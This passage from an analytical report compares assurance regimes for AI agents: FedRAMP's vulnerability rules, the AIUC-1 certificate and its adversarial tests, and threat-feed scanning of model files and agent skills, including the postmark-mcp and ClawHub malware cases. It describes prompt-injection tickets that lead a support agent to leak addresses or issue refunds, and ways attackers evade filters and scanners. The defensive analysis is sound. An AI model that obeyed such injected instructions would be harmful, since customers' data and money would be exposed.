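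Both rules again use "should". FedRAMP's notice on the subject interprets the first as a requirement that providers must follow unless they have valid technical reasons not to. The notice also suggests that a provider may not need a full repair once the flaw is no longer reachable from the internet, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to repair even mitigated flaws.

On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to prioritise repairs by factors such as public exposure and known exploitation. Because of this order, FedRAMP brought forward the compulsory date for its new vulnerability rules from June 2027 to 7 December 2026 for services on both paths.

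Threat intelligence therefore has a clearer place here than in ETSI's specification. FedRAMP names it among the techniques for finding vulnerabilities, along with penetration tests and rewards for outside researchers, and the catalogue gives some of it a date. The catalogue lists flaws in software products, though, so a new way of wording a malicious ticket would not appear in it. (Scanning model files and agent add-ons against such lists is a separate practice.)

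### What the assessor examines

At least once a year, an independent assessor recognised by FedRAMP must examine all the indicators for a 20x service in Class B, C or D. The assessor checks that the provider's measures match their description and work. These checks must be technical, including a review of the underlying code where appropriate, because documents and screenshots are not enough.

The pilot rules were more explicit about the automated checks. Assessors had to examine whether the checks were effective and complete, whether anyone could have compromised their integrity, and whether they covered every part of the service. For the support agent, an assessor would read the code that compares versions with test results and might find that it ignores changes to the system prompt, so Monday's edit would never have caused a failure. ETSI's specification has no equivalent requirement to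 inspect the measuring software, so FedRAMP's arrangement gives outsiders better reason to trust the provider's measurements. However, a change to the checking code soon after the assessment could still escape outside review for most of a year.

FedRAMP also allows its assessors to advise the provider on improving its security or its checks, unless the advice would compromise their objectivity. Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 are not allowed to give such advice. The FedRAMP rule makes assessors more useful to the provider, but they may be reluctant to criticise a check they suggested earlier. In the pilot, FedRAMP made the final decision itself and did not allow assessors to recommend for or against authorization.

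The evidence in an application must also be recent. A provider applying for Class B, C or D must submit its own checks from the past seven days and an independent assessment from the past three months. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, the assessor can limit the review to changes made since then.

### What happens when checks fail

A failed check starts a repair process, and the vulnerability rules do not make suspension automatic. This is the main difference from ETSI's "living certificate", which a certifier's software could revoke on the day of a bad result. FedRAMP can require a corrective action plan and can make extra reports a condition of that plan. FedRAMP (2026) has added the status "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)" to its public list of services, so an agency can see that a service has a problem but still holds its certificate.

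FedRAMP revokes certification as a penalty for not following its rules. A provider that has not adopted the new vulnerability rules by 7 December 2026 can keep its certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. In July 2026, some providers failed to answer a test message sent to the security inbox that FedRAMP requires them to maintain. FedRAMP (2026) gave them until 4 August to submit a plan and set revocation for the next day. This shows that FedRAMP is willing to threaten revocation at short notice, although it did so over unanswered email rather than a failed security check.

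Agencies decide for themselves whether to use a service, and they receive the monthly reports. FedRAMP recommends that they generally review only vulnerabilities that are rated above N2 and are either overdue or accepted. An agency that follows this advice would not learn about the edited prompt if the company repaired it on time. This is sensible for agencies that oversee hundreds of services, but it means that only the company sees the results of much of the daily checking.

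### The second pilot and the priority for AI

FedRAMP tested this approach at its Moderate security level in a second pilot from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. Only three groups could apply: providers that had passed the first pilot, AI services with priority status, and certain services in critical demand, such as compliance tools. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). A first cohort, limited to three participants, received authorizations on 6 March, and six more providers had received them by 27 April.

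Its account of the pilot is favourable. Providers could build automated checks into their existing tools, and reviews went faster when providers had clearly defined what counted as a failure and the assessor had reviewed the checking code. Assessors, however, were unsure how deeply to test and how much of a service to cover. The account gives no figures on how many checks failed or how quickly providers fixed the faults, so it shows that providers can run the process but not that their services became more secure.

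FedRAMP prioritised AI services because of government demand. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* describes an earlier framework that favoured chat interfaces, coding tools and image generators. On 18 August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began prioritising conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. The criteria include single sign-on, role-based access control and real-time analytics. According to GSA (2025), which houses FedRAMP, a provider also had to be able to meet the 20x pilot requirements within two months of qualifying.

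These requirements apply to office software in general and do not cover the quality or safety of a chatbot's answers. FedRAMP's account of the second pilot does not name the authorized products, so it is unclear how many are AI services.

### The service around the model

The 46 indicators concern the accounts, networks, logs, backups, suppliers and configuration of the cloud service around a model. None requires a test of what the model says or does, but some would still help with the changes that affected the retailer's agent in February.

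The indicators would help most with the new address tool. One calls for strictly defined functions and privileges, and another calls for limiting each user or device to the access it needs. A provider that took both seriously would have to decide which addresses the agent may look up. If the provider restricted the tool to the address of the customer who wrote the ticket, a manipulated ticket could not expose any other customer's address.

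The model update is a harder case. The indicator on testing changes would apply if the provider deployed the new version itself. But the provider's tests could check only that the service starts, responds within two seconds and rejects users without a password. The new model would pass all three while following malicious instructions more readily than the old one. A supplier's unannounced update might not count as a change at all, as under ETSI's rules. Another indicator covers monitoring third-party software for known vulnerabilities, but a greater readiness to follow malicious instructions would probably not be published as one.

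No indicator would require the provider to test February's new injection technique. If someone found that it worked, the vulnerability rules would arguably apply, since they cover all weaknesses in a service, not only faults in code. FedRAMP's definition of an internet-reachable vulnerability fits prompt injection well because it includes harmful input that reaches an internal component indirectly, as a ticket reaches the model. The same rule allows a provider to stop treating a flaw as reachable once a filter blocks the harmful input. This works for attacks with a recognisable form, but a filter that stops every known wording of a prompt injection may fail against the next one, so a provider could claim the longer deadline too early.

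FedRAMP explained this scope in a 2024 draft of its framework for emerging technologies. It wrote that it does not certify the nature or quality of what a service does, or whether the service suits an agency's needs. Agencies judge that themselves, using a much wider set of criteria. FedRAMP's role is to help them protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their data, although the draft allowed for extra information such as performance metrics.

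The division makes sense for most software. A central programme can check once whether a provider encrypts its backups, but the quality of a chatbot's answers depends on whether an agency uses it for tax questions or for drafting letters. The division works less well for an agent with tools. If a malicious ticket persuades the agent to reveal another person's file, the agent has breached confidentiality, which FedRAMP is meant to protect. An agency that wants evidence about such behaviour has to test for it or use another scheme, such as the private certificate AIUC-1.

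### OSCAL and measurements of AI models

FedRAMP's machine-readable evidence could in principle include measurements of a model's behaviour. The best-known format for such evidence is NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). In OSCAL, a catalogue lists controls, a profile selects those that apply, and a component definition describes how a product implements them. An assessment plan sets out the tests, the assessment results record the outcomes, and a plan of action tracks fixes for any failures. Software can read all of these documents, so an agency could automatically compare this month's results with last month's.

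FedRAMP's 2026 certification rules require JSON files that match FedRAMP's own schemas instead of OSCAL, although the April 2026 paper *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* describes OSCAL as mandatory for all FedRAMP authorizations. The paper uses OSCAL for the controls and results of its software, which can log a failed control, raise an alert or halt the pipeline.

The paper adds 16 properties to OSCAL for describing checks on AI. Some define the check itself, including its metric, its threshold and the period it covers. Others link the check to a risk, a treatment for that risk and a company policy. Three more record why the threshold is defensible, what remaining risk the company accepts and whom it consulted. These three would have been useful in ETSI's first example, which doesn't explain its limit of 0.5%.

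In the first trial, the software checked a simple credit-scoring model and its data, a public set of 1,000 German loan applicants.

| Check | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller class relative to larger class in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Ratio of outcomes between men and women in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Ratio of outcomes between age groups in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
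| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | 0.70 | Pass |
| Difference in the model's decisions between men and women | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The software recorded the failure as a risk and opened an item in the plan of action. Its strictest setting would have stopped the training. The researchers had adjusted the training data to reduce differences between men and women, but not between age groups, so the age problem remained.

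Two of the passes are weaker than they look. The paper gives separate rates for women and men, 35.16% and 27.68%, and calculates a ratio of 0.787, which is below the 0.80 threshold. It does not explain why this differs from the 0.818 in the results. The accuracy threshold is also very low. A ratio of 0.429 between the classes means that about 70% of applicants belong to the larger one, so a model that assigned everybody to that class would be about 70% accurate and would treat men and women identically. It could pass both checks on the model, or come close, without having learned anything about credit.

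The second trial used a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. It showed that the same software can handle a very different kind of model. The software evaluated accuracy measures by age and gender and produced 37 rows of results, but the paper doesn't report any of the scores.

Both trials produced evidence before deployment. The new properties can also describe checks on a running system, but the paper leaves the software for those checks, and any trial on a language model, to future work. The paper's lead author founded the company that develops the software. The code is public, so others can repeat the credit-scoring trial.

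## A private certificate for AI agents: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private certificate for an individual AI agent, and the assessment includes attacking that agent. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, certifies an organisation's procedures, and FedRAMP does not certify how a model behaves. The start-up behind AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) described the company's goal as building the insurance, audits and certification that companies need before they can use agents safely.

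The fullest public account of the scheme is AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company filed in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The filing includes the standard's text as of 15 July. The scheme requires outside testing of the agent at least every three months and a full reassessment every year. Fin, a company that holds the certificate, states in its glossary page *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate is valid for twelve months.

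AIUC also revises the standard about once a quarter. The April 2026 release changed or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, according to *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, an explainer by the vendor CraftedTrust. Aguardic, another vendor, counted 49 requirements before the July release, and the July text has 51. The two additions seem to cover leaked passwords and keys, and insecure code. Certificates issued a few months apart may therefore rest on different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which release the auditor used.

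| Area | Requirements | Example | Subjects of outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | None |
| Security | 10 | Detect malicious input | Resistance to attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Block answers outside the agent's purpose | Harmful answers, out-of-scope answers, other risks on the vendor's list |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls | Invented answers, tool calls |
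| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each change | None |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks | None |

Only six of AIUC-1's 51 requirements call for outside tests of behaviour. Auditors check the others from documents, settings, code and logs. A few are optional, including one on letting users stop or redirect the agent while it works. For the two requirements on society, the main evidence is test results from the underlying model's developer, so AIUC-1 adds little new information there.

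### From scoping to certificate

Suppose a software vendor sells the support agent to many shops, and one of them asks for an AIUC-1 certificate. The vendor first chooses an auditor. Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026), and others have followed. The vendor and the auditor then decide which agent to assess and review how it is built. According to Fin, the whole process takes four to ten weeks.

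Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a critique by a cybersecurity executive, points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but the July text of its standard has none. The vendor could certify the support agent with its refund tool and leave out the address tool. A shop that uses both tools would then be running a different system from the one certified.

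Next, the auditor looks for evidence that the controls exist and work. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, describes this as a review of production code, configuration and logs. AIUC's filing uses an unauthorised refund as its example. The auditor would confirm that the agent can call only approved tools, that refunds have a limit and that the software records every tool call. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so an agent could pass without it.

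AIUC runs the adversarial tests itself. It tested the voice agents of the audio company ElevenLabs with more than 5,000 simulated attacks modelled on documented failures, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, AI carries out and analyses much of the testing, and people make the final check. For the support agent, one test might be a ticket with hidden instructions to refund somebody else's order.

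The vendor then fixes what failed. The standard requires it to assign each finding an owner and a deadline based on severity. After a retest, the auditor completes its report, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

Schellman says its role includes "certification guidance" as well as collecting evidence. This guidance may be limited to explaining the process. If it also includes advice on controls, the arrangement is looser than under ISO/IEC 42001, which forbids such advice.

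### How attack catalogues enter the tests

AIUC-1 calls for a taxonomy of attacks, for example one based on NIST's classification, to determine which kinds of attack testers try. The attacks include prompt injection, malicious tool calls and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. According to Schellman, the standard also draws on MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10.

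A taxonomy makes testers less likely to overlook a whole kind of attack, but it changes much more slowly than the attacks do. February's new way of disguising instructions counts as prompt injection, so a tester could mark that category as tested without trying the new method. The categories can also be out of date. In the July 2026 text, AIUC still suggests the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although it lists the 2025 edition among the sources for its filing.

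The standard also calls for vendors to review their detection of malicious input every quarter, for example by adding rules for new techniques. It sets no deadline for testing newly published techniques. If AIUC tests the support agent in late January and the disguise appears in early February, nobody outside the company has to try it until late April.

### What counts as a failure

The July text has no numerical pass mark, so it does not specify how many of 5,000 attacks may succeed or whether a single unauthorised refund is enough to fail an agent. The vendor grades severity on a scale it sets to match its own tolerance for risk, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. It is reasonable not to set one pass mark for every agent, because a wrong refund of $5 matters less than a wrong answer about a drug. But two certified support agents may have met different criteria. In AIUC's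 refund example, the report records the criteria along with the findings and repairs, so a shop would learn more from it than from the certificate.

It is also unclear what happens if an agent does badly in a quarterly test. Fin describes the tests as a condition of keeping the certificate valid, so a vendor that skipped one would presumably lose it. The July text lists the vendor's duties but has no rules for suspending or withdrawing a certificate. AIUC's filing and the announcements by Schellman, Sensiba and the audit-software company Fieldguide (2026) mention no suspensions so far. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

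### Changes between tests

The standard has the vendor list the changes that need formal approval and name a person to approve each one. It suggests including changes of model, major changes to the system prompt, added or removed filters, changes to how people use the agent, and anything that moves the agent's test scores by about 10%. The vendor must run its own tests before deploying such a change. The July text does not require AIUC or another outsider to repeat their own tests before the next quarterly date, even if the model is new.

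AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is stricter than its own standard. AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess the affected risks after any material change, including changes to the model, prompts, tools, permissions and the "threat environment". All of the support agent's security problems in February would qualify. Under the text of AIUC-1, the model provider's silent update might not trigger even an internal test, because the vendor did not choose a new model. The address tool would trigger one only if the vendor had put new tools on its list. The new injection technique would not trigger one, because it is not a change to the system.

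Many software companies release a new version every week. If a vendor does this, quarterly tests by outsiders cover about four of its 52 versions a year, and buyers depend on the vendor's own tests for the rest. A vendor that knows the test dates can also hold back a risky release until a test is over. Quarterly tests are still a clear improvement on yearly audits of procedures, because someone outside the company attacks the agent four times a year.

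### What a clean result proves

The calculation for the 300 malicious test tickets extends to any number *n* of independent tests. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that none of them exposes a failure, equal to 5% and solving for the failure rate *p* gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 clean tests, the limit is about 0.3%, which leaves room for 3,000 failures in a million similar conversations. With 5,000 clean tests it is 0.06%, or 600 failures in a million.

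The limit for any one kind of failure is higher, because only some of the tests check for it. If 500 of the 5,000 tests concern tool calls, a clean result limits the rate of unauthorised tool calls to about 0.6%. The limit also rises if the tests are not independent. If the 5,000 tests are 100 scenarios, each reworded 50 times, and the agent handles all versions of a scenario in the same way, there are in effect only 100 tests and the limit is 3%.

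If 20 of 1,000 tests fail, the vendor may adjust its filter until all 1,000 pass. The formula does not apply to that second run because the vendor fitted the repair to the tests. AIUC would need new scenarios to find out whether the agent had improved in general, and the July text does not specify whether a retest must include any.

The bound also does not cover an attacker who chooses what to send. Suppose one in 2,000 possible wordings of a malicious ticket works. The agent then has a 61% chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure. An attacker who tries 2,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. The failure rate for those later tickets could be close to 100%, even though the test result was accurate for a random sample. The payment system's refund limit is better protection against such attacks than any test score.

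### The link with insurance

AIUC's name refers to underwriting, the process of deciding which risks to insure and at what price. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reported at the launch that companies that meet AIUC's standard can get policies from large insurers that work with it. In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company to put such a policy into effect. The policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, such as giving a caller incorrect information.

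The argument for this link is that insurance makes careless testing expensive. An ordinary auditor is paid whether or not the client's agent later causes harm, whereas an insurer has to pay for the harm. Reinsurance News quotes AIUC as saying that the price and availability of cover depend directly on audit results, so safer systems get better terms. Neely (2026) argues in *AIUC $40m* that a premium disciplines companies faster than any framework document. An insurer that expects to pay for wrong refunds has a reason to ask how many test tickets succeeded.

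Whether the argument applies to AIUC itself depends on who pays the claims. According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders say that losses on certified agents would fall directly on the company. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, describes a weaker connection in *AIUC-1 Explained*, in which AIUC earns a commission on the policies and a further commission that depends on how the insurer's business performs. Suppose, with invented figures, that insurers collect $10 million in premiums, pay AIUC 15% of that and add another 5% if claims stay low. If claims reach $20 million, the insurers lose at least $10 million, while AIUC keeps $1.5 million and misses a $500,000 bonus. AIUC might also lose its insurers and its reputation, which could matter more than the bonus. If Mindgard is right, though, most of the direct cost of a bad test falls on the insurers, and the safeguard works only if they examine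 AIUC's methods themselves.

Insurance also covers only some kinds of harm. If the support agent reveals a customer's address and she never learns of it, she makes no claim and nobody's premium rises. An insurer can accept an agent that fails fairly often if the losses are small and the premium is high enough. Policies also have exclusions, which Neely advises company directors to ask about. The market is new, so insurers have little claims history to check whether good test results predict low losses.

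### Who checks AIUC

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and has a financial interest in the insurance. Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations write the standard, accredit the certifiers and certify the clients. Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the most serious question about the scheme, and reports that another critic, Zack Korman, sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

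Outside auditors provide a partial check, since they collect the evidence on controls. However, the vendor chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business and need AIUC's approval. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, then audited the customer-service company Cresta while AIUC observed, and announced its full accreditation in November. An auditor in this position could probably report a weak control at Cresta without much difficulty, but it would have less reason to report that AIUC's own tests were too easy.

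AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related objection to proposals for overseeing the most advanced AI developers. It argues that developers should not choose their own safety auditors and that the law should instead require liability insurance, so that insurers would have money at stake in the assessment. AIUC-1 comes with insurance, but the vendor still chooses the auditor, and the scheme is voluntary, so a vendor that expects a poor result need not apply.

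AIUC acknowledges some of this. It disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". It also wrote that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. Its marketing is less careful. When Fieldguide's agents received the certificate in May 2026, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". (He was referring to Fieldguide's platform, which also supports AIUC-1 audits, so the company is both a certificate holder and a supplier to auditors.)

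In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, partnered with AIUC. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the result as AIUC-1 combined with SOC 2, the AICPA's established report on a company's general controls. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The partnership could give AIUC-1 some of the outside authority that Zeltser found missing, particularly if the AICPA took over accrediting auditors. In early November, Sensiba still referred to AIUC as the accrediting body.

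### Do certified agents fail less often?

The public case for AIUC-1 rests mostly on how demanding the process is. In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC claims that the tests "proved the robustness" of the product, but a reader would need to know the number and severity of the failures to judge that. Fieldguide's announcement mentions thousands of adversarial scenarios but gives no incident rates. Neither Schellman nor Sensiba compares certified agents with uncertified ones. Zeltser, who discloses no stake in the scheme, treats a report as useful evidence that someone tested the controls, a more modest claim than that the agent is safe.

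Comparing incident rates between certified and uncertified agents could mislead, because careful vendors are more likely to apply for a certificate. It would be better to follow the same agents before and after certification, or to check whether agents that fail more tests later cause more insurance claims. Insurers will eventually have the data for the second comparison. If they published it, buyers could see whether AIUC's tests predict problems with agents in use.

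## Scanning model files and agent add-ons against threat feeds

Under AIUC-1, almost three months can pass before an outsider tries a newly published attack on a certified agent. Checks for known malicious files can happen much sooner, because software can compare an operator's files with a threat feed every hour. These checks matter most for the parts of an AI system that come from strangers, such as downloaded models and agent add-ons.

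### What the feeds contain

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the best-known list of software flaws, and it gives each publicly known flaw its own number. Operators' software can match entries to their inventory by product and version. CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the source of some FedRAMP repair deadlines, is a small selection from this list. Both lists are of limited use against malicious programs, because such programs rarely get a CVE number.

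An indicator of compromise is a trace of a particular attack, such as an attacker's domain name or the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so a match is very strong evidence that the file is the known malicious one. But if an attacker changes even one character in the file, its hash changes and the old indicator no longer matches.

Catalogues of techniques describe how attackers work, so they stay useful for longer. MITRE ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, and MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue covers attacks on computers in general. To turn an entry on prompt injection into a test, somebody still has to write the malicious tickets and decide what counts as a failure. Incident reports take even more work. They describe what happened to particular victims, usually in prose, so a reader has to extract the affected product, the indicators and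 the technique before software can use them.

Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a standard format for all these items. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to look for, the date from which it applies and, optionally, an expiry date and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Separate records link the indicator to a piece of malware, a technique or an attacker, and the publisher can revoke an item that turns out to be wrong. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the companion standard for delivery. A publisher's server offers collections of items, and the retailer's software can request everything added since its last request, which may include incorrect indicators.

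### postmark-mcp, from publication to decision

The postmark-mcp case shows how an item in a threat feed leads to a decision, and how much damage can occur before the item exists. The package was an MCP server, a program that gives an AI agent tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. It let an agent send email through the company Postmark, which had no involvement in the package. A developer published it under Postmark's name on npm, a public registry for JavaScript packages, and kept it harmless for 15 versions. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, version 1.0.16 followed on 17 September 2025. It added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server.

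The security company Koi found the line after its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. A day later, Snyk, another security company, added the entry *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) to its database. The entry has no CVE number.

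Suppose the retailer's support agent used postmark-mcp to send its replies, and the retailer's software received Snyk's entry on Friday 26 September. The security team first judges how reliable the source is. Snyk's entry credits Koi's researcher, so it does not independently confirm Koi's report. Koi sells protection against such packages and so has an interest in alarming readers, but its report identifies the exact line of code, version and receiving address, which anyone with a copy of the package can check.

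Next, the team looks for the package in its AI bill of materials. A reliable match needs the registry, name and version. Koi points out that Postmark maintains a legitimate project with the same name on GitHub. This inventory may also be out of date. If the agent's software fetches the newest release each time it starts, the inventory can still show 1.0.15 while the agent runs 1.0.16. The team therefore checks the server and finds version 1.0.16, installed on 18 September.

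The match does not prove that customers' data has leaked, since the agent might send its mail another way. To check, the team searches the email logs for blind copies to the address in Koi's report. They find about 1,600, equal to about eight days' worth of mail at the agent's rate of 200 replies a day.

The same afternoon, the team removes the package, blocks the address and replaces every password or key that the agent has sent by email. Staff send replies by hand until the agent has another mail tool. The retailer had to act itself because installed copies kept working even after the developer deleted the package from npm. The team then reopens the assessment. The result for the refund limit still stands if the package had no access to payments, but the team has to repeat every test of where customers' data goes with the new mail tool.

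The retailer reacted within a day of Snyk's entry, but the leak had already lasted eight days. Other checks could have found it earlier.

| Check | 18–24 September | 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| CVE numbers | No match | No match |
| Package name and version in Snyk's database | No match | Match |
| File hash against known malware | No match | Match only if a feed has added the hash (Koi's indicators include none) |
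| Comparison of version 1.0.16 with 1.0.15 | New line that copies every email | New line that copies every email |
| Email log against the list of permitted recipients | Unknown recipient | Unknown recipient |

The last two checks compare the system with its own earlier version or with the retailer's policy, so they need no threat feed and can catch an attack on its first day. Comparing versions takes more effort, though, because most updates change many lines and someone has to judge which changes matter.

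The total damage is uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT puts total downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 a week.

### Model files on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where anyone can publish AI models. Many of the files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands as soon as somebody loads the file. An attacker can therefore publish a working model that also steals passwords.

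Several companies scan model files. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the platform runs ClamAV, an antivirus program, on every file each time someone saves a change to a repository. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, provides the scanning. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, but a visitor could easily take the missing badge as a sign that the file is safe.

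Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025. The company also used a CVE entry for Keras, a library for building neural networks, to create a new detection. JFrog rescans public models every few hours and continuously updates its database of known malicious models, according to its *Detecting Malicious AI Models*.

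In October 2025, Hugging Face began working with VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from about seventy antivirus engines. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) announces continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million public repositories but describes a narrower procedure. When someone opens a page, Hugging Face compares the hashes of the files there with VirusTotal's database and displays any existing results. It sends no file contents, which protects privacy, but files that VirusTotal has never examined get no result. These probably include newly created malicious models. VirusTotal (2025) wrote that it was adding specialised tools for pickle and other model formats, but neither company's announcement includes detection figures.

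*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports how Hugging Face labelled a set of harmless and malicious models. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners both flagged harmless Keras models that contained a "Lambda layer", a feature for adding custom code. Hugging Face displays the most severe label from any scanner, so it marked these models "Unsafe". More seriously, it labelled two malicious models "Safe". Both used skops, a format that none of the scanners supported.

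False alarms are a known problem for these companies. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious, and that JFrog built its scanner to reduce false alarms. JFrog claims, according to SecurityBrief, that its analysis eliminates over 96% of false positives and found 25 malicious models that other scanners missed. The harmless Keras models are a counterexample, but a few test files cannot show how often the scanner is wrong overall.

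*DITTO* (2026) ran a larger test, comparing pickle scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The best existing scanner had an F1 score of 0.776, and the paper's own scanner scored 0.966. F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 only if a scanner finds every malicious file and raises no false alarms. The paper's scanner found all 92 malicious models and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The malicious set includes attacks that the researchers had discovered themselves, so the comparison probably favours their scanner.

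Even a 0.7% false-positive rate is high for a public platform. If one in 1,000 models is malicious, the scanner would find all 1,000 malicious ones in a million models but also raise about 7,000 false alarms, so seven out of eight alarms would be wrong.

### Add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a user's own computer and can run commands and change files there. Users extend it with "skills", small packages of mainly written instructions that sometimes include scripts. Most users get them from ClawHub, a public registry. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) reported an analysis of more than 3,016 skills, hundreds of which showed malicious characteristics. Many of these were only carelessly made, with excessive permissions or with passwords left in the code, but one publisher accounted for 314 malicious skills.

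No antivirus engine flagged "Yahoo Finance", one of that publisher's skills. The package contained almost no code, but its instructions required users to download and run malware from elsewhere. On macOS it was a variant of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal identified the skill with Code Insight, a tool that uses a language model to read the whole package and summarise what it would do.

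ClawHub began scanning all its skills with VirusTotal the same month, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). OpenClaw says that ClawHub packs each skill into a ZIP file, computes the file's hash and looks the hash up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no Code Insight result for that hash, ClawHub, unlike Hugging Face, uploads the whole package for analysis. It automatically approves skills with a "benign" result, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

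A daily rescan helps when VirusTotal gets new information about an old file. It helps less if an attacker changes only the program that a skill downloads, because the skill and its hash stay the same. OpenClaw expects some false alarms, warns that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe, and acknowledges that a carefully written prompt injection will not appear in a threat database.

### Scanners that disagree

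*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub as of 31 May 2026. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware. A static analyser searches code and text for dangerous patterns. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to judge whether a skill asks for too much authority or conceals what it does. ClawHub then used its own language model, almost always GPT-5.5, to give each skill a verdict based on the three results and other information, such as the skill's origin.

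| Scanner | Skills flagged | Flagged skills with the verdict "clean" | Flagged skills with the verdict "malicious" (206 in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 1,847 | 150 |
| Static analyser | 4,434 (6.6%) | 1,355 | 26 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 13,633 | 14 |

Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one of the three scanners, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three. Of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, 50 had not been flagged by any scanner. One of the 206 openly helps its users get past bot detection. It need not contain malware or harm the person who installs it, so a registry that wants to exclude it needs a written policy as well as a threat feed.

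The number of flagged skills with a "clean" verdict is only a rough estimate of false alarms, because nobody checked the published verdicts by hand and the language model's inputs included the scanners' results. The paper was also written by employees of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which run the registry and one of the scanners. But the disagreement between the scanners does not depend on the verdicts, and *Context Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern on another registry, Skills.sh. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills there, and only 33 were flagged by all five.

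An operator therefore has to decide how to combine the results. If the retailer blocked every skill that any scanner flags, it would lose 53% of ClawHub's skills. If it blocked only skills that all three flag, it would stop at most 14 of the 206 malicious ones, because SkillSpector flagged no more than that. It would probably do better to block every malware match and have a person review the other alarms.

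Better scanners would reduce this work but not eliminate it. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* (2026) found 95% of the dangerous skills in one labelled set and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones. Some of the skills it missed never reached its language model because simpler filters had already marked them safe.

### Late and wrong entries

Malicious skills continued to appear after ClawHub began its scans. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more on 25 June, including two that steal data from Macs. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), published in October, refers to an analysis of 35,878 skills, almost twelve times as many as had been analysed in February.

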